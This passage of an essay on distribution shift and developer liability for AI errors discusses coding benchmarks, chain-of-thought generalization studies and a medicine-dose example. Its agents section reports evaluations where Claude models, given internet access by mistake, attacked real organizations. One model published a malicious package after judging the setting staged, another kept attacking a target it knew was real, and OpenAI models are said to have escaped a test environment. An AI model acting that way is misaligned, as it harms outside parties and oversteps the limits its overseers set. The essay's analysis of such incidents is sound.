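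The best models solved all 80 problems in Python. The highest score in the rare languages was 11.2 percent, which GPT-5.4 achieved in Befunge-98 when allowed up to five attempts with error messages. The inventors of these languages made them difficult on purpose, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the whole gap.

A follow-up study shows how easily tools can move the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar tasks. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra let models edit files, run programs and test their work in four of the languages. GPT-5.4 then solved 99.7 percent of the problems, according to *The Metaprogramming Reflex* (2026), a blog post about the study. With error messages alone, it had averaged about 5 percent in those languages. The strongest agents often wrote a Python program that generated the unfamiliar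 code, which replaced a rare task with a common one.

Tools did not help every system this much. Kimi K2.5 solved only 11.3 percent in the follow-up, and the project's *EsoLang-Bench* website reports that in an earlier test, the coding agent Codex scored 13.8 percent in one language. But GPT-5.4's results suggest that a model can fail at a task in one product and do it routinely in another, so a developer can't tell from the training data alone whether the model will be able to do it.

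The syrup question is familiar if we describe the task as "calculate a dose", but less familiar if we describe it as "calculate a dose in milliliters from a weight in pounds and a limit per kilogram". Lawyers can also describe a type of harm broadly or narrowly.

### Combinations of familiar parts

To answer the syrup question, a model must convert pounds to kilograms, multiply by the dose and divide by the strength of the syrup. Its training data surely included examples of each step. Researchers dispute whether a model can be trusted to combine such steps through chain-of-thought reasoning, in which it writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

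Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided the problem of unknown training data by training models from scratch on an artificial task. The models applied two operations to short strings of letters: replacing each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and moving the first letter to the end. In one experiment, the training examples included every two-step combination of these operations except moving the first letter to the end twice.

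The models were right every time on combinations from training but only 0.01 percent of the time on the missing one, even though they wrote the intermediate steps for it correctly. Models trained on strings of four letters also failed on strings of three or five. Zhao and colleagues conclude that such reasoning mostly reproduces patterns from training and fails under even moderate shifts.

The models the researchers trained from scratch had at most 3 billion parameters, far fewer than leading chatbots. They also fine-tuned two existing models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and saw similar trends, which weakens the objection about size but doesn't remove it. The difference in the variety of training data is more serious. Training on only two operations does little to push a model toward a general method for combining them, while web data contains countless combinations. The failure was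 also easy to repair by adding examples of the missing combination, even when they made up only about 0.015 percent of the data.

Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) are more hopeful in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*. They prove that a model's expected error on a new multi-step task is at most the sum of its errors on the separate steps, multiplied by a factor that does not grow with the number of steps. In their example, a model that has learned to translate English into French and French into German can translate English into German without training on that pair.

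The two papers don't necessarily conflict. Liang and colleagues assume that training covers each step in the form the new task requires, and that the model writes down everything the next step needs. But Zhao and colleagues trained their models on complete two-step tasks. Errors can also accumulate across steps without contradicting the theorem. If each step has an independent 1 percent chance of going wrong, a chain of 20 steps fails about 18 percent of the time. Sharma and Chopra cite a 2026 test in which leading models had to recognize a mathematical property of nested functions. The models' scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from about 1 with two layers of nesting to about 0.2 with a hundred.

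If familiar steps are enough to put a question inside the distribution, the syrup question was well inside it. A developer who takes this view can at least test the three steps separately, then a sample of their combinations.

### The pattern of use

The same question might come from a nursing student or from the parent of a feverish child. The text, the task and the steps are identical, so a model that sees only the question is equally likely to get the calculation wrong. But the student needs a number, while the parent may also need advice to check the label and ask a pharmacist. This resembles concept shift, because the right response to the same input has changed.

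People also change how they use a model in response to what it does. If the first few answers are good, the parent may stop checking later ones. She may then write that the child spat out half the syrup and ask how much more to give, which she would not have asked without the previous answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this feedback between outputs and prompts as a new feature of such models. It compares keeping a model reliable to monitoring a changing system rather than certifying a fixed classifier.

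Under this definition, the parent's question may well be out of distribution, but the company is in the best position to know that because it has records of how people use its chatbot.

### Agents and misconfigured tests

An agent, a model that acts through software tools, creates many of its own inputs. It runs a command, reads the result and chooses the next command. One odd choice can lead to a page or an error message it would otherwise never have seen. If each action has a 2 percent chance of producing an input unlike anything in training, the chance that this happens at least once in 50 actions is about 64 percent.

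Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which its Claude models had to break into fictional companies and find a hidden piece of information. The models were told they had no internet access, but they had it because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm, and they broke into the systems of three real organizations. Meta and Google also disclosed in 2026 that misconfigured environments had let models reach real organizations during tests.

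The immediate cause was ordinary misconfiguration. Anthropic calls the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It acknowledges that checking every internet connection beforehand could have prevented them. Developers can do that check without a theory of what the models had learned.

There was probably some distribution shift as well. In most of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, the model has no internet access and the instructions state this correctly, so any system it can reach is part of the exercise. If the models' training was similar, being able to reach a system would have reliably indicated that it was fictional, until someone left a connection open. Anthropic does not describe the training in enough detail to confirm this. One model, Mythos 5, considered that it might be on the real internet, but took the date, 2026, as proof that the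 setting was staged. It then published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

The three models also behaved differently in similar circumstances. Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognizing that the target was real, while a newer research model stopped. An open connection can't explain that difference. But, as Anthropic itself says, three incidents are too few to show that newer models are safer.

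Calling this distribution shift would not excuse the company, because people misconfigure networks all the time. The incidents were rare, though. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six that were affected, so someone who read 10,000 of them at random would have had about a 64 percent chance of missing all six. OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment through a software flaw that nobody knew about, which is much harder to check for than a misconfigured network. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler, in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, concludes that after these two disclosures the risk is "no longer hypothetical". A company that runs such tests now has notice that both kinds of failure can happen.

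### Does the missing boundary help the developer?

One could argue that a developer can't excuse a failure on the syrup question by calling the question out of distribution. She has to say which distribution she means, and under three of the four definitions her opponent could answer that the question was inside it. She also chose to train the model on nearly everything and to offer it for nearly any purpose, so she can't easily complain that a customer put it to an unusual use.

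The opposite argument is that the excuse of unforeseeability becomes stronger, because nobody can list everything people might ask a chatbot the way a carmaker can list road types and rainfall. McCoy and colleagues raise the same difficulty when they ask how a finite number of tests can reveal a system "whose potential scope is infinite". A similar concern may explain why the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce is lenient toward developers of general-purpose models when a use was unforeseeable.

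The second argument is correct that no set of tests can be complete, but a developer can choose sensible tests without a boundary. She can start with what people ask and how badly a wrong answer could hurt them. Parents ask about medicine doses, so she can write a thousand such questions with different units and strengths and check the answers with a calculator. The experiments by McCoy and colleagues also give her a reason to look first at rare versions of common tasks and at answers that seldom appear in print.

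The first argument goes too far if it makes her responsible for every wrong answer. Even if she can't show that a question was out of distribution, she may not have been careless. She might have tested thousands of dose questions and found almost no errors. Someone might instead ask for the dose as a program in Befunge-98 and give a child whatever dose it printed. She could then reasonably say she had no reason to test for that, whether or not the training data included a few such programs.

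Her position is weaker with agents, because she can limit what they are able to do. She can't sample in advance every situation an agent will create for itself, but she can block its network connection and confirm that the block works. That protects outsiders whether or not the agent's next input is familiar.
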